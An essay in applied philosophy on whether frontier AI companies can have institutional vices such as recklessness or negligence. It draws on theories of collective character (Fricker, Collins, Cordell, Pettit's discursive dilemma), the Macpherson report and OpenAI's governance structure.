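# Institutional Vice and Collective Character in AI Companies

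## What does it mean to call a company reckless or arrogant?

Institutional vice is a lasting disposition to act, attend or judge badly that an organisation carries in its structure, procedures or culture, so that it can outlast the people who work there. People call a ministry arrogant, a bank reckless or a council department negligent, and they seldom say whether they mean the staff, the organisation or both. Philosophers dispute whether an organisation can have a character of its own or whether such descriptions only sum up the people in it. The dispute now bears on frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Critics and some former employees call these companies reckless or arrogant, often without making clear whom or what they mean.

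### The Macpherson report

Britain has had a long public argument over a similar charge against a police force. In 1993 a gang of white teenagers in London stabbed Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager, to death. In 1999 Sir William Macpherson, a former High Court judge, called the Metropolitan Police institutionally racist in *The Stephen Lawrence Inquiry*, his report on how the force had handled the murder. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2009) quotes his definition in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*. Institutional racism is a "collective failure" to give people an appropriate and professional service because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin. It shows in processes, attitudes and behaviour that put minorities at a disadvantage through "unwitting prejudice, ignorance, thoughtlessness and racist stereotyping". Fricker stresses that a force can meet this definition without any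 officer holding racist attitudes.

The treatment of Duwayne Brooks illustrates what Macpherson meant. Brooks was Lawrence's friend, a fellow victim of the attack and the main witness. He knew where the attackers had last been, yet nobody suggested taking him to search the area, and nobody seems to have tried to calm him or to accept that he was telling the truth. Every officer present might sincerely have denied any ill will towards black people, but they would still have failed to listen to him.

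Macpherson's claim was about something that could persist in the force's "ethos or culture", its unwritten norms and habits of attention, for as long as the force failed to recognise the causes and deal with them. Much of the public discussion was nevertheless about whether he was accusing individual officers of racism. Sir Paul Condon, then the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, had already rejected the term "institutional racism" for his force, The Independent reported, warning that officers and the public would take it to mean that most policemen "go about their daily lives with racism in their minds and in their endeavour". This misreading is easy to make because many sentences about groups do describe their members individually. Fricker's example is "People who choose Swedish cars are safety conscious", which is a remark about each buyer. If the charge against the police were of this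 kind, it would seem easy to refute by finding enough decent officers.

Terms for institutional vice can also be applied too broadly. The Commission for Racial Equality told Macpherson that most public bodies, including the National Health Service, are institutionally racist. That may have been true, but people learn little about a particular organisation from a word that fits nearly every large one.

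The argument had moved little a generation later. In 2023 Baroness Louise Casey's review, which followed the murder of Sarah Everard, again found the force institutionally racist, and also misogynist and homophobic. The new Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, accepted that the force had systemic failings and that there were racists, misogynists and homophobes in its ranks. But he would not use the word "institutional", which he considered political and said "means a lot of things to different people" (The Independent, *Casey report*). *Suella Braverman backs Met Police chief as she rejects ‘institutional racism’ label* (Dearden, 2023) reports that the Home Secretary supported him. Rowley was right that the word is ambiguous, but one can respond to that either by dropping it or by distinguishing its meanings.

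### Members, groups and rules

Fricker gives an example that carries over easily to companies. Suppose someone calls a child protection service negligent. They may mean an individual, such as a social worker who neglects a family in their sole charge, or the manager who is ultimately responsible. They may mean a group acting together, such as a team that shares responsibility for passing on information and fails to do so. Or they may mean the rules, as when the service has no procedure for handing over cases when someone falls ill or leaves.

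"The company is reckless" has the same three readings. On the individual reading, enough of its members, or the ones who matter, are reckless. An engineer might switch off a monitor to save an afternoon, or an executive might approve something known to be dangerous. On the collective reading, the recklessness belongs to people acting as a body, such as a launch committee that keeps approving launches with warnings still open because everyone has come to regard that as normal in its meetings. On the structural reading, the fault is in the procedures, which let the product team set the testing deadline and give nobody the authority to stop a release. Each reading calls for different evidence and a different remedy. Dismissing the executive would not give anyone the authority to stop a release, and a new rule may do very little to change how the committee acts.

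The collective reading requires a group that is more than a crowd. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes the philosopher Peter French's distinction between aggregates and conglomerates. An aggregate is a loose collection of people, such as onlookers at a road accident, and any blame for what they do falls on them as individuals. A conglomerate, such as a business corporation, has procedures for making decisions and taking in new members, and these preserve its identity as people come and go. So a company can be the same entity in 2026 as it was in 2020 even if hardly anyone from 2020 remains, and it must persist in this way to have lasting traits.

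Fricker is stricter about the structural reading than ordinary speech is. She argues that procedures by themselves cannot literally have vices, because they are not agents, have no will and cannot earn praise or blame. A service without a handover mechanism is only figuratively "negligent" until people run it and cases get lost. Structure still matters in her account, because good procedures encourage good conduct, and whether they do so is a basic test of their design. But it follows that we cannot infer a vice from an organisation chart, or a virtue from a well-drafted safety policy, without looking at what people do with them.

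A collective vice is a vice that belongs to an organised group as a group. An institutional vice is a collective vice sustained by the organisation's structure, procedures or culture, so that newcomers pick it up and it persists after the people who started it have left.

### A disposition, with a bad motive or without one

A vice is a disposition, a standing tendency that shows itself in certain circumstances. Just as glass is fragile while it sits on the shelf, a company can be reckless in a quarter with nothing to launch if it would cut its tests short as soon as a rival announced a release date. To count as a trait, the tendency must also be fairly stable. Fricker credits a group with a virtue only if it reliably lives up to its aims over a suitable span of time and contexts, and her account of vice mirrors this.

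Such a tendency can be bad because of its motive or because of the performance it leads to, whatever anyone's motives are. Fricker imagines a research team whose members are jointly set on presenting their findings as proven, even if they have to falsify the evidence. Their motive is bad. Performance matters in the case of four soldiers on night watch who each cover one point of the compass. They are vigilant as a team, whether they care about the camp or are just following their training. If the next night's watch jokes, plays cards and falls asleep, it is negligent, even without malice. Fricker thinks kindness and generosity better fit the motive model, while vigilance and justice better fit the skill model, which looks at performance.

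Negligence is the failure to notice or guard against a risk that one should have noticed. Of the vices that people ascribe to AI companies, it is the clearest case of a missing skill, and even a company full of conscientious people can be negligent. Arrogance has more to do with motive. An arrogant company treats its supposed superiority as a reason not to answer to others or accept their correction. Recklessness is harder to classify as either a missing skill or a bad motive. A reckless company knows about the risk and may be very good at noticing risks, but it is at fault for what it is willing to accept to get what it wants.

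A vice also need not involve a lack of skill. A company can be extremely good at something, such as deflecting criticism, and be worse because of it. The doctoral thesis *Corrupted* rejects the contrary assumption, which it calls the deficiency thesis and traces to an analogy between virtues and skills.

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about epistemic vices, the vices that concern knowledge and belief. Meehan (2024), in *Epistemic Vices in a Non-Ideal World*, describes these as "dispositions, attitudes and ways of thinking that make us bad thinkers" and examines three accounts of them. Quassim Cassam's obstructivism counts a trait as a vice because it systematically gets in the way of knowledge. Alessandra Tanesini's motivationalism explains vices by bad motives. Heather Battaly's personalism also appeals to motives, but allows that people can have a vice without being responsible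 for acquiring it. If bad effects are enough, a company has an epistemic vice when its internal warnings regularly fail to reach the people who decide. If a vice needs a bad motive, we first have to explain what it means for a company to have one. Battaly's point is also relevant to companies, because most employees inherit workplace habits they had no part in forming.

### What a vice is not

A careful company can do one reckless thing. It may release a model too early in a bad week, then recognize the mistake and change its practices. The release was still wrong, but Fricker holds that a vicious action must flow from the agent's character. A single act is therefore evidence about a company's character, sometimes strong evidence, but judging the act reckless is not the same as judging the company reckless.

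Outcomes are an even less certain guide. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, considers everyone who drinks too much and drives home. Most arrive safely, but one hits somebody. That driver is guilty of more than the others because he injured someone, but it does not follow that he is more at fault as a person. Similarly, if two AI companies release systems after the same thin testing and only one system does serious damage, the public will call that company reckless and may never hear of the other, though they behaved alike. Luck can also make a group look better than it is. Fricker gives the example of a jury of bigots whose prejudices happen to cancel out, so that the verdict is fair but the jury deserves no credit for it.

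Bernard Williams held that luck does affect our moral assessment of people, even when nobody could have foreseen it. He may be right about praise and blame, but anyone who wants to predict what a company will do next year should discount luck as far as possible, because the company's disposition is what will persist.

Legal liability is different from bad character. Law and custom sometimes hold a whole group responsible for what a few members did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions sailors who lose shore leave over several shipmates' misconduct, and parents who are legally liable for the acts of their young children, but nobody infers a shared flaw of character from either. Conversely, arrogance in itself is not illegal. Recklessness does have a legal sense, which *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) gives as the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable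 risk, but a court judges particular conduct, so its verdict need not settle what the company is generally like.

### The companies

The question concerns a few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic profess a mission to benefit humanity, so outsiders can hold them to a standard that ordinary software firms don't set for themselves. Their leaders also warn of extreme danger from the technology they build. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed slowing down frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk agreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Unlike tobacco companies, which spent decades denying that their product did harm, these companies keep building a product they say is hazardous. They are also growing very fast and competing with one another. David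 Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026 saying its culture is broken, oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches in three and a half years there, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

### What philosophers have written

Very little philosophical work deals directly with the vices of AI companies, and the closest work is on related subjects. Outside AI, Baird and Calvard, of the University of Edinburgh's business school, have written about epistemic vice in organisations. They object that researchers often treat what an organisation knows as a question of method or information processing and leave out the ethics. Meehan ends her thesis with a chapter on institutional vices, which she thinks can indicate how far an institution deserves trust. *Corrupted*, by contrast, urges caution about Fricker's account of collectives.

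AI ethics usually focuses on the individual practitioner. *AI virtues* (2020), for example, asks which biases stop people in the field from being just, honest and caring. It also notes that whole organisations can fail to act on their values, as when corporate reports are full of ethical vocabulary while the business behaves badly. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) comes closer to the question of collective character. It describes institutions that substitute market position or control of infrastructure for good grounds, so that others defer to them without sufficient reason, and adds that one can identify such an advantage "not by malice but by structure". This pattern partly resembles arrogance, though the paper's own terms are authority and legitimacy.

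Forstenzer, Chubb and Kidd (2026), in *The dark side of technomoral life*, make the most explicit case for bringing vice into AI ethics. They criticise the field for relying on a narrow set of concepts, such as autonomy, justice and fairness. They also criticise it for "bright siding", which means favouring talk of virtue, flourishing and moral progress, and so saying little about vices, failings and how new technologies can make people worse. To fill this gap, they propose the concept of technomoral vice, drawing on work about epistemic vice and about corruption, the process by which conditions damage someone's character.

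The criticism is fair, but it does not amount to a theory of vicious companies. Their abstract takes its leading example from academia, promises cases of "techno-vice in everyday life", and does not mention AI companies. An earlier conference version, *A Vice Framework for AI* (Chubb, Forstenzer and Kidd, 2023), warned of "corrupting techno-social systems" that could make future workplaces worse. *Epistemic corruption and the research impact agenda* (2021), by the same three philosophers, described how academic structures harm researchers' character. In that paper, institutions cause individuals to develop vices. A theory of vicious companies has to explain how an institution could itself have a vice. The work on corruption supplies at least part of the mechanism, since people whom a company has trained into bad habits go on to run its committees and write its rules.

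## Can a company have a vice that none of its members has?

The simplest answer is no. According to simple summativism, a group has a trait if and only if all or most of its members have it. A company is reckless if most of its people are reckless, and one could check the charge by assessing them individually. The view is attractive because it doesn't require a company to have a mind beyond the minds of the people who work there.

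But checking whether a company's members have a vice requires deciding whom to count. In *Corporate Vice*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins asks whether to include shareholders, outside agents or the most junior staff, and whether everyone must have the trait, or most people, or only the directors. It seems natural to count everyone equally in a firm with a democratic culture, and to count outside agents in a firm that leaves many decisions to them. But these answers depend on the firm's structure and culture, which summativists had hoped to avoid relying on.

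### The church committee

The standard counterexample is in Reza Lahroodi's *Collective Epistemic Virtues*. He imagines a church committee that is closed-minded about gay rights although each of its members is open-minded. As individuals they take arguments on the subject seriously, but when they meet they dismiss the same arguments without discussion. Perhaps each of them wants the others to think he follows the church's line, or keeps quiet because he expects powerful people outside the committee to react badly.

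The committee case refutes simple summativism, but not a more careful version. Fricker, who is not a summativist, gives the more careful summativist's reply in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*. She compares the committee to a football team of uncompetitive people who come to care about winning whenever they play together. Each of them is competitive on the pitch, even though this is out of character, and the team's competitiveness is the sum of their contributions. In the same way, each committee member is closed-minded during the meeting.

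The reply is sound but limited, and it makes the staff list much less useful. Someone who had interviewed every member at home would have wrongly predicted an open-minded committee, and replacing all the members with other open-minded people might change nothing. In Lahroodi's second case, which Fricker mentions in a footnote, two committees with the same members can have different traits because their remits differ.

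### One person, several roles

Fricker wants a case that does not depend on social pressure, which may be absent. She finds one in what the philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls practical identities. One person can face a decision as a parent, a professional, a friend or a Christian, and each role brings its own commitments, which sometimes conflict.

Her example is the committee of an amateur dramatics society. Its members live nearby, and as residents they are tired of the society, which occupies the town hall and fills all the parking places on Thursday evenings, and would not mind if it closed. But as committee members they are committed to keeping it going, and each of them knows which attitude to bring to a meeting. The church committee's members gave way to pressure, whereas here the role requires the commitment. The summativist cannot find this commitment by looking at the residents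 apart from the committee, because they have it only as members.

In a commercial counterpart that Collins describes, a company might be dishonest even though all its staff are scrupulously honest at home, because they keep home and work strictly apart. Or the staff might all be liars and cheats in private but work for a company organised so that nobody can lie or cheat on the job.

### Joint commitment plus reliability

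Fricker builds her own account on Margaret Gilbert's idea of joint commitment. Several people make a joint commitment when each openly shows willingness to do something with the others "as a body", and all of them know that all have done so. Gilbert's example is going for a walk. If two people have set off together and one suddenly jumps on a passing bus, the other is entitled to an explanation. For Fricker, this entitlement gives the word "commitment" its content. Gilbert calls the resulting group a plural subject. Its members have only pooled their wills, so they behave rather as one person would without the group having a mysterious mind of its own.

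What the members commit to depends on the virtue. If the virtue depends on motive, they commit to a good end because it is good. For example, a research team might commit to thoroughness and agree to run its experiments once more. If one researcher moves on to something else instead, the others may ask why. If the virtue depends on skill, as with the four soldiers on night watch, the members need only commit to the end and to a good way of reaching it. In both cases, the group must also achieve its end reliably.

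Fricker attributes vice to a bad motive or a lack of skill. The card-playing watch is negligent because its members never commit themselves to vigilance. So a group can have a vice either because its members share a bad commitment or because they lack a good one.

Lahroodi objected that joint commitment requires too much self-awareness, since people often don't know their own virtues and vices. Fricker answers that people can know what they have committed to without thinking of it as a virtue or a vice. In *Group Character*, De Rooij (2022) applies this to the church committee, whose members may regard their dismissals as loyalty to doctrine. The committee can therefore be closed-minded without anyone proposing that it should be.

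Joint commitment also seems to require unanimity, and real groups are seldom unanimous. Fricker deals with this by distinguishing several ways of belonging to a group. Suppose a few people on an appointments committee care about equal opportunities and agree to press for them. The others, whom she calls passengers, don't care much but go along at meetings. They are party to the commitment, though they deserve less credit than the members who pressed for it. A committee could consist entirely of passengers if the institution's procedures are good enough that the commitment comes with the job. Fricker would still call such a committee virtuous, provided it reliably delivers equal opportunity.

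Stowaways are members who sit on the committee but take no part in its commitment, so strictly speaking only the other members have the trait, not the committee as a whole. This matters more for vice than for virtue. In a police station with a racist canteen culture, an officer who refuses to join in the nicknames and jokes is a stowaway and has no share in the collective blame. Refusing can take courage, because members have the right to rebuke anyone who backs out of a commitment, whether it is good or bad. In a company, people who object to a reckless practice may face the same pressure from colleagues who don't feel strongly about it themselves.

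### Is anything left over for the group?

Sean Cordell (2017) argues in *Group Virtues* that Fricker has shown less than she claims, because she uses "individual" both for a person acting as a member of the group and for the same person outside that role. Her examples show that the dramatics committee's devotion can't be reduced to what its members feel as residents, but not that it is anything more than what each is committed to as a member. On his account, the night watch is vigilant because each soldier, in his role, commits himself to vigilance, and the watch has no vigilance beyond those commitments.

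Fricker also stresses that some roles are "intrinsically group-involving". Cordell answers with the example of a relay team. A runner cannot commit herself to a relay without relying on the ideas of a team, an event and its rules, none of which is a fact about her alone. But the commitment is still hers, and we can tell it apart from her teammates' commitments. Cordell grants that the runners also commit themselves to one another, as a defender of Fricker might add, but he points out that each member still makes her own commitment to the others.

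*Collective Virtue* (Byerly and Byerly, 2016) distinguishes two ways summativism can be false. The group's trait may depend on traits that people have only as members, or it may belong to the group itself. Fricker argues for the first, and Cordell can accept most of what she says about it. The phrase "none of its members has it" is ambiguous in the same way. If it means that nobody has the vice in private life, Fricker's examples are enough to show that this is possible. If it means that nobody has it at work either, her examples are not enough, because on her account the members have the vice in their roles.

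Cordell also has a practical worry. Anyone who wants to address sexism in a group has to find out which rules are sexist, who maintains them, who ignores the sexism and who resists it. Attributing the sexism to the group as a whole may obscure these differences. That is a good reason to keep asking about individuals, but it does not show that the attribution is false.

Anita Konzelmann Ziv (2012), in *Institutional virtue*, ties the group more closely still to the personal character of its members. Her example is the fire brigade that faced radioactive contamination at Fukushima. She finds it pointless to imagine a brigade of cowards who were brave only in their role as firefighters, since what they did went beyond anything the role required. She argues that people create institutions to carry out certain duties, so an institution shows virtue only when it does more than those duties require.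 Joint commitment cannot explain such virtue, in her view, because it entitles members to rebuke one another, and nobody deserves blame for not being a hero. De Rooij replies that the rebuke Gilbert had in mind is something like the reproach people direct at themselves when they resolve to exercise and then don't, rather than moral blame.

Even if Konzelmann Ziv is right about virtue, her argument does not apply to vice. A company can be negligent by falling short of its duties, and her argument does not imply that its members must be negligent too.

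Her own proposal does have such an implication. She borrows a model of consensus from Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, in which people repeatedly revise their views according to how much weight they give one another. In Lehrer's example, George and Mary divide a sum between two charities. Suppose George wants 80 per cent to go to the first charity and Mary wants 20. George gives his own view a weight of 0.6 and Mary's 0.4, while Mary gives her own 0.7 and George's 0.3. After one round of averaging, George wants 56 per cent and Mary 38. After two, they want about 49 and 43, and eventually both settle near 46.

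Konzelmann Ziv thinks a brigade's bravery could emerge in a similar way, as firefighters learn over many call-outs how far they can rely on one another. But a weighted average never falls outside the range of the figures averaged. If a company's appetite for risk formed like this, the company could end up more reckless than most of its members, especially if they gave the boldest person the most weight, but never more reckless than that person.

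### Joint commitments in large firms

Collins thinks Fricker's account does not suit large corporations. She considers it "incredibly rare" for enough of a large corporation's members to have any joint commitment, let alone one to display some trait as a group. Fricker's account requires cohesion among members, but many employees feel alienated from their work. If character depended on joint commitment, large companies would have hardly any.

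This objection is strong for vices of motive, such as a shared determination to mislead the public. Negligence raises a different difficulty. The card-playing watch was negligent because it lacked a commitment. If such commitments are rare in large firms, Fricker's account risks making nearly all of those firms negligent, which would make it no more useful than a definition of institutional racism that fits most public bodies.

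De Rooij adds two objections, both illustrated with an invented tobacco company. Its greedy and dishonest executives have spent decades casting doubt on the health risks of smoking. When their reputation begins to hurt profits, they rename the firm Honest Tobacco and jointly commit it to honesty for its own sake, though privately each of them agrees only for the money. If the firm is so efficient that it acts on the new policy at once, de Rooij argues, then on Fricker's account it already has the virtue of honesty, which makes the virtue too easy to acquire. People normally acquire a virtue through long practice, and we praise them partly for that history. Fricker could answer that a firm has to prove itself over time before it counts as reliable, but de Rooij thinks reliability alone would not make the motive deep.

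His other objection is that joint commitments are unstable. No single executive may withdraw without the others' consent, but all of them together can drop the policy whenever it stops being advantageous. Fricker's later work, as de Rooij reports it, relies on the right of rebuke to keep members in line, but that right helps only while somebody still holds to the commitment. Likewise, if an organisation's vice were only a joint commitment, its members could get rid of it by agreeing to stop. Casey's review found the Metropolitan Police institutionally racist 24 years after Macpherson did, which suggests that such a vice can be much harder to remove.

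Byerly and Byerly avoid some of these problems by replacing commitment with disposition. In their version, a group has a virtue to the extent that its members are disposed, as members, to behave in the ways characteristic of that virtue. People can commit to caution without being cautious. Dispositions also come in degrees, so a company can be somewhat careless, or more careless than a rival.

They also drop the requirement of reliability. They imagine a fragile glass that never breaks because a magician casts a spell on it each time it falls. The glass is still fragile. Similarly, a company may have a careless disposition even if its record is spotless because an outside inspector always catches its dangerous mistakes in time.

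### The callous company

In all the accounts so far, the members have the trait, or a tendency towards it, in their roles. Collins describes a case in which nobody has the trait, even at work. One member is forgetful, another is miserly and a third is selfish. Together with the company's structures and procedures, these failings can make the company callous, though none of the three is callous.

She gives only this outline, but an example can fill it in. Suppose a company's product has injured some of its customers. The employee who receives their letters forgets to pass many of them on. The budget holder is reluctant to pay to investigate the ones that do arrive, and the manager above them both attends only to work that will help him get promoted. None of them is indifferent to suffering, and any of them might have been moved by meeting one of the injured people. Yet the company behaves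 as if it did not care about these customers.

Whether this is a vice depends on whether a trait that arises by accident can be one. Fricker describes a case similar to the jury of bigots, a debating society whose members' opposed prejudices cancel out, so that its debates as a whole are neutral. Adding up those prejudices would never produce neutrality, so Fricker counts the society as another case against summativism. But she denies that its neutrality is a virtue, because nobody in the society is responding to the demands of fairness, individually or together. The society has only a "shadow" of the virtue. She applies the same rule to vice, so an accidental by-product does not count as one.

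Collins's company seems similar to the debating society. If a careful employee replaced the forgetful one, the letters would reach the right desk and the callousness might disappear within a week. Under Fricker's rule, the callousness would never have been a real vice, whatever the injured customers thought.

Cordell remarks in a footnote that a debating society's balance need not be accidental, since whoever runs it could choose prejudiced members on purpose. De Rooij adds that if someone with authority to act for the society keeps choosing members to preserve the balance, its neutrality is stable and there is a reason for it. He is open to calling such a society virtuous.

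A company can keep a bad mixture in place in much the same way, whether or not anyone intends it. If it promotes managers for cutting costs, pays bonuses on sales alone and never checks whether anyone answers complaints, it will tend to produce a similar result with different people in the same jobs. The callousness is then not just an accident of who happened to work there, so Collins's case passes Fricker's test, though it would fail if the mixture were a coincidence.

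Callousness raises a further difficulty because Fricker treats kindness as a virtue of motive. Its opposite would therefore seem to require a bad motive, or at least the absence of a good one, and it isn't obvious what that means for a company. Collins can answer only by relying on her wider theory that a company's structures, procedures and ethos are part of its character. Negligence is easier to attribute to a company because it is a failure of skill. If forgetful, miserly and selfish employees regularly fail to guard against a danger, and the company's procedures let this happen, the company is negligent regardless of what any of them wants.

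None of the three members in Collins's example is callous, but all of them have faults, and those faults cause the damage. The example therefore does not show that entirely conscientious people could make up a callous company.

### The same vice in different people

Collins has a second argument, which applies even when some members share the company's vice. It relies on multiple realisability, the idea that the same higher-level trait can rest on different things at a lower level. Suppose a company's employees are callous at work. The company could have been just as callous with forgetful, miserly or selfish people in their place. So, Collins argues, we should not identify the company's callousness with the traits of its current employees.

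Byerly and Byerly illustrate the reasoning with a research team that remains cautious when one member leaves and another joins. They consider why the team did not claim more than its evidence supported, and propose testing any explanation by asking whether the effect would have been absent without the supposed cause. The team might well have overclaimed if it had not been cautious, but it would still have held back if its members had been different people with different traits, provided that it was still a cautious team. The team's caution therefore explains its restraint better than a list of its members and their traits.

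Whether a particular group passes this test is a question of fact. A team may be cautious only because one statistician insists on extra checks, in which case it will stop being cautious when she leaves. The argument is more convincing when a trait has already outlasted a change of staff, as when a company still ignores complaints after replacing everyone in its complaints department. Cordell could still insist that the vice at any moment consists in what the current staff do in their roles. He may be right, but describing those people would not tell us what to expect from their successors.

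### A team of ten and a company of thousands

Fricker's account works well for a research team of ten. The members can openly tell one another what they are committed to, and if one skips a test, the others can ask him why. An outsider can interview them to find out who leads, who goes along and who refuses. Cordell's questions about who did what also have answers. If such a team is reckless, its recklessness will mostly consist in what its members do in their roles, and it may end when they agree to stop or when two of them leave.

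In a company of thousands, most employees have never met and have made no open commitment to one another. Smaller groups within it, such as the board or the committee that approves launches, can still make joint commitments, and Fricker's account applies to those groups. But she has no easy way to get from a reckless committee to a reckless company. Employees who have never heard of the committee's commitment are not party to it, so they are stowaways by her definition, and a group with stowaways does not, strictly speaking, have the vice as a whole. Collins, by contrast, accepts that a company will often have a trait because enough of its role-bearers have it, particularly if the company is closely held, and that important members may count for more.

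Accounts like Collins's and de Rooij's suit a company of that size better, because they look at how the organisation works. De Rooij treats a group as an agent if something in it serves as beliefs, something serves as desires, and the group can act on both together. In a company, market analysts may supply the beliefs and managers may set the goals, and other people can take over either task. An AI company that started as a research team and now employs thousands has changed from one kind of group into the other. Most of its present staff were not party to anything its first ten researchers promised one another about safety, and those promises will affect their work only if the company's procedures, incentives or habits have passed them on.

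## What is a company's character made of, and which of its traits are vices?

Collins locates a company's character in its structures, procedures, ethos and emotions. Like de Rooij, she takes a functionalist view of group agency, in which a company counts as an agent if it functions as one over time and in different circumstances, whether or not it has an inner life.

### Structures, procedures, ethos and emotions

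A structure consists of roles and the relations between them, mostly lines of reporting and delegation. Collins's *Organizations as Wrongdoers* compares it to a recipe, which has roles for onion and garlic and specifies how they combine, whichever onion the cook picks. OpenAI's structure joins a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, to a for-profit company, the OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, and a Foundation committee oversees safety across both bodies. But every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sits on the Group's board, although OpenAI planned for one more to leave that board within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid fragmented governance. Most of the people who can replace the Group's directors are therefore Group directors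 themselves. That could weaken oversight even if all of them were conscientious, and could continue to do so after others replaced them.

Procedures are the methods by which a company forms its judgements and decisions, such as formal votes, bargaining or plain command. Good procedures can make up for ordinary human lapses. de Ridder (2022), in *Three models for collective intellectual virtues*, describes the Mathematical Tables Project, which between 1938 and 1948 employed up to 450 previously unemployed people to compute mathematical functions by basic arithmetic. The mathematicians in charge used six to eight different checks on each calculation, so the tables could be reliable even if the workers were not unusually careful. Conversely, Collins thinks procedures can be authoritarian or officious despite the best efforts of the people who apply them. OpenAI announced that the Group's charter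 and governance would establish that "safety decisions must always be guided by this mission". This procedural rule specifies what decision-makers must consider, but not how they should combine their views when they disagree.

A company's ethos covers what counts as success there, what people notice first and what they think they may say. The legal scholar Pamela Bucy looked for it in things an investigator can check, such as how a firm treated earlier offences and how it trains, monitors and pays staff. Collins considers such a list incomplete. It might show how much a company spends on training but not whether a junior engineer thinks she can delay a launch. Employees may also dislike the ethos they sustain, as when they all follow a norm of overwork that each of them would like to end. When David Robinson left OpenAI and called its culture broken, he was criticising its ethos. Changing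 the reporting lines or showing that each manager means well would not answer that criticism.

Official inquiries make similar charges. According to Collins, Australia's Banking Royal Commission found that the country's biggest banks had forged signatures and charged fees to dead customers, and it attacked their "culture" of "dishonesty and greed". The commission held the banks themselves culpable, but left others to decide whether prosecutors should focus more on the banks and less on individual advisers.

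Emotions are the hardest of the four to attribute to a company. An emotion usually involves judgements and desires as well as a feeling. On a functionalist view, a company can have judgements and desires, which show in what it tends to do and what it rewards and punishes. Some philosophers think these judgements and desires are enough to assess a company's emotions morally. Others also look at what members feel in their roles, and Collins argues that such feelings can belong to the organisation itself.

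A company that is afraid in the functional sense would reward people who reported danger, and would slow down when they did. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of extreme danger from AI, but their warnings don't show that either company is afraid in this sense. If a company promoted people for shipping on time whatever they had reported, only its leaders would be afraid.

The philosopher Seumas Miller, whose account de Ridder uses, instead lists structure, function, culture and a system of sanctions. Sanctions fit easily under procedures and ethos, but the two lists do differ on function. Miller treats an organisation's purpose as part of its make-up, while Collins uses purpose as the standard for telling good traits from bad ones.

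### Three directors and a release

A company needs a procedure for combining its directors' opinions into a decision. Suppose a board of three may release a model only if its tests are adequate and its safeguards hold. Director A believes both conditions are met, B believes only the first is, and C believes only the second is.

| Director | Are the tests adequate? | Do the safeguards hold? | Release the model? |
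|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

None of the three directors has reasoned badly, but the company's decision depends on what they vote on. A majority accepts each condition for releasing the model, so the company releases it if the chair takes a vote on each condition and draws the conclusion from the results. But two of the directors oppose the release, so the company holds the model back if they vote on the release itself.

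Pettit (2001) named this problem the discursive dilemma in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*. It arises when a majority accepts each condition for a decision but only a minority accepts all of them. Pettit generalised it from a paradox that legal scholars had found in courts with several judges. His example is a worker-owned company whose members must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They have agreed to do so only if the danger is serious and the protection is effective.

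If a board votes separately on two conditions for releasing a model, and fractions *p* and *q* of the board accept them, the fraction that accepts both may be as low as *p* + *q* − 1. Two-thirds majorities on each condition therefore guarantee only that one third of the board accepts both. Three-quarters majorities guarantee one half, so a board that required them could not release a model that most of its directors opposed. The guarantee weakens as conditions are added. With three conditions and three directors who each reject a different one, every condition passes by 2 to 1, and the board releases the model although all three directors oppose its release.

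The same thing can happen when the chair asks for objections. In the original example, one director thinks the tests are inadequate and another thinks the safeguards will fail. Either objection would be enough to stop the release, but each loses by 2 to 1 when the board votes on it separately. Pettit describes this as a second form of the dilemma, in which any one of several reasons is sufficient. A company that requires a majority for each objection can overrule most of its directors without anyone noticing that most of them object.

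Pettit, writing about democracy, prefers a group to be consistent as a group where it can. But he notes that a group can also restore consistency by keeping its conclusion and revising its view of one of the conditions. For a board with a dangerous product, it seems wiser to hold the model back and re-examine the tests and safeguards, because the board can usually still release the model later but may be unable to undo a release.

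*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2004) presents the dilemma as one instance of a general theorem that List and Pettit had proved two years earlier. The theorem shows that no procedure for combining people's judgements can satisfy certain minimal conditions and always produce consistent results. A group therefore cannot ensure consistency by simply counting its members' opinions on each question. According to *Collective Wisdom*, List and Pettit hold that a group must be able to form its own judgements to be a full agent, and that this requires an organisational structure, such as a voting procedure or a protocol for deliberation. An expert panel has such a structure, unlike a crowd of pedestrians.

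The three directors show that a company can make a judgement that most of its board rejects, but a single such release may be an accident of how the chair put the question. If the board always votes this way, and nobody checks whether the directors outvoted on separate points add up to a majority, the company has a standing tendency to release models that most of its directors think are not ready.

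### A vice without a group mind

Companies have many standing tendencies, and most of them are not vices. *A Theory of Collective Virtue* (Baddorf and McKay, 2024) proposes a test called Imitationism. An organised group has a vice if it has a reasonably broad and stable disposition that imitates the individual vice in function and in content. A broad disposition shows in a suitable range of circumstances, so a group that is careless on one occasion will usually be careless on a similar one. The disposition imitates the vice in function if it plays much the same part in the group's conduct as the vice does in a person's. It imitates the vice in content if it is directed at the same things. Courage, for example, involves an attitude to danger, so a courageous group needs something about danger, such as an official stance on it.

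This does not require a group mind. Baddorf and McKay doubt that groups literally have beliefs or desires, since they think only creatures with minds can. But things without minds can still be about something, as a written sentence is. We explain some of what the Roman Catholic Church does by its opposition to birth control, much as we would explain a person's conduct by their opposition to it. Baddorf and McKay take the success of such explanations as good evidence that some group states are about something, or have content. Some philosophers hold that all content ultimately depends on consciousness. Baddorf and McKay answer that a group's states may derive their content from conscious minds, as written sentences do.

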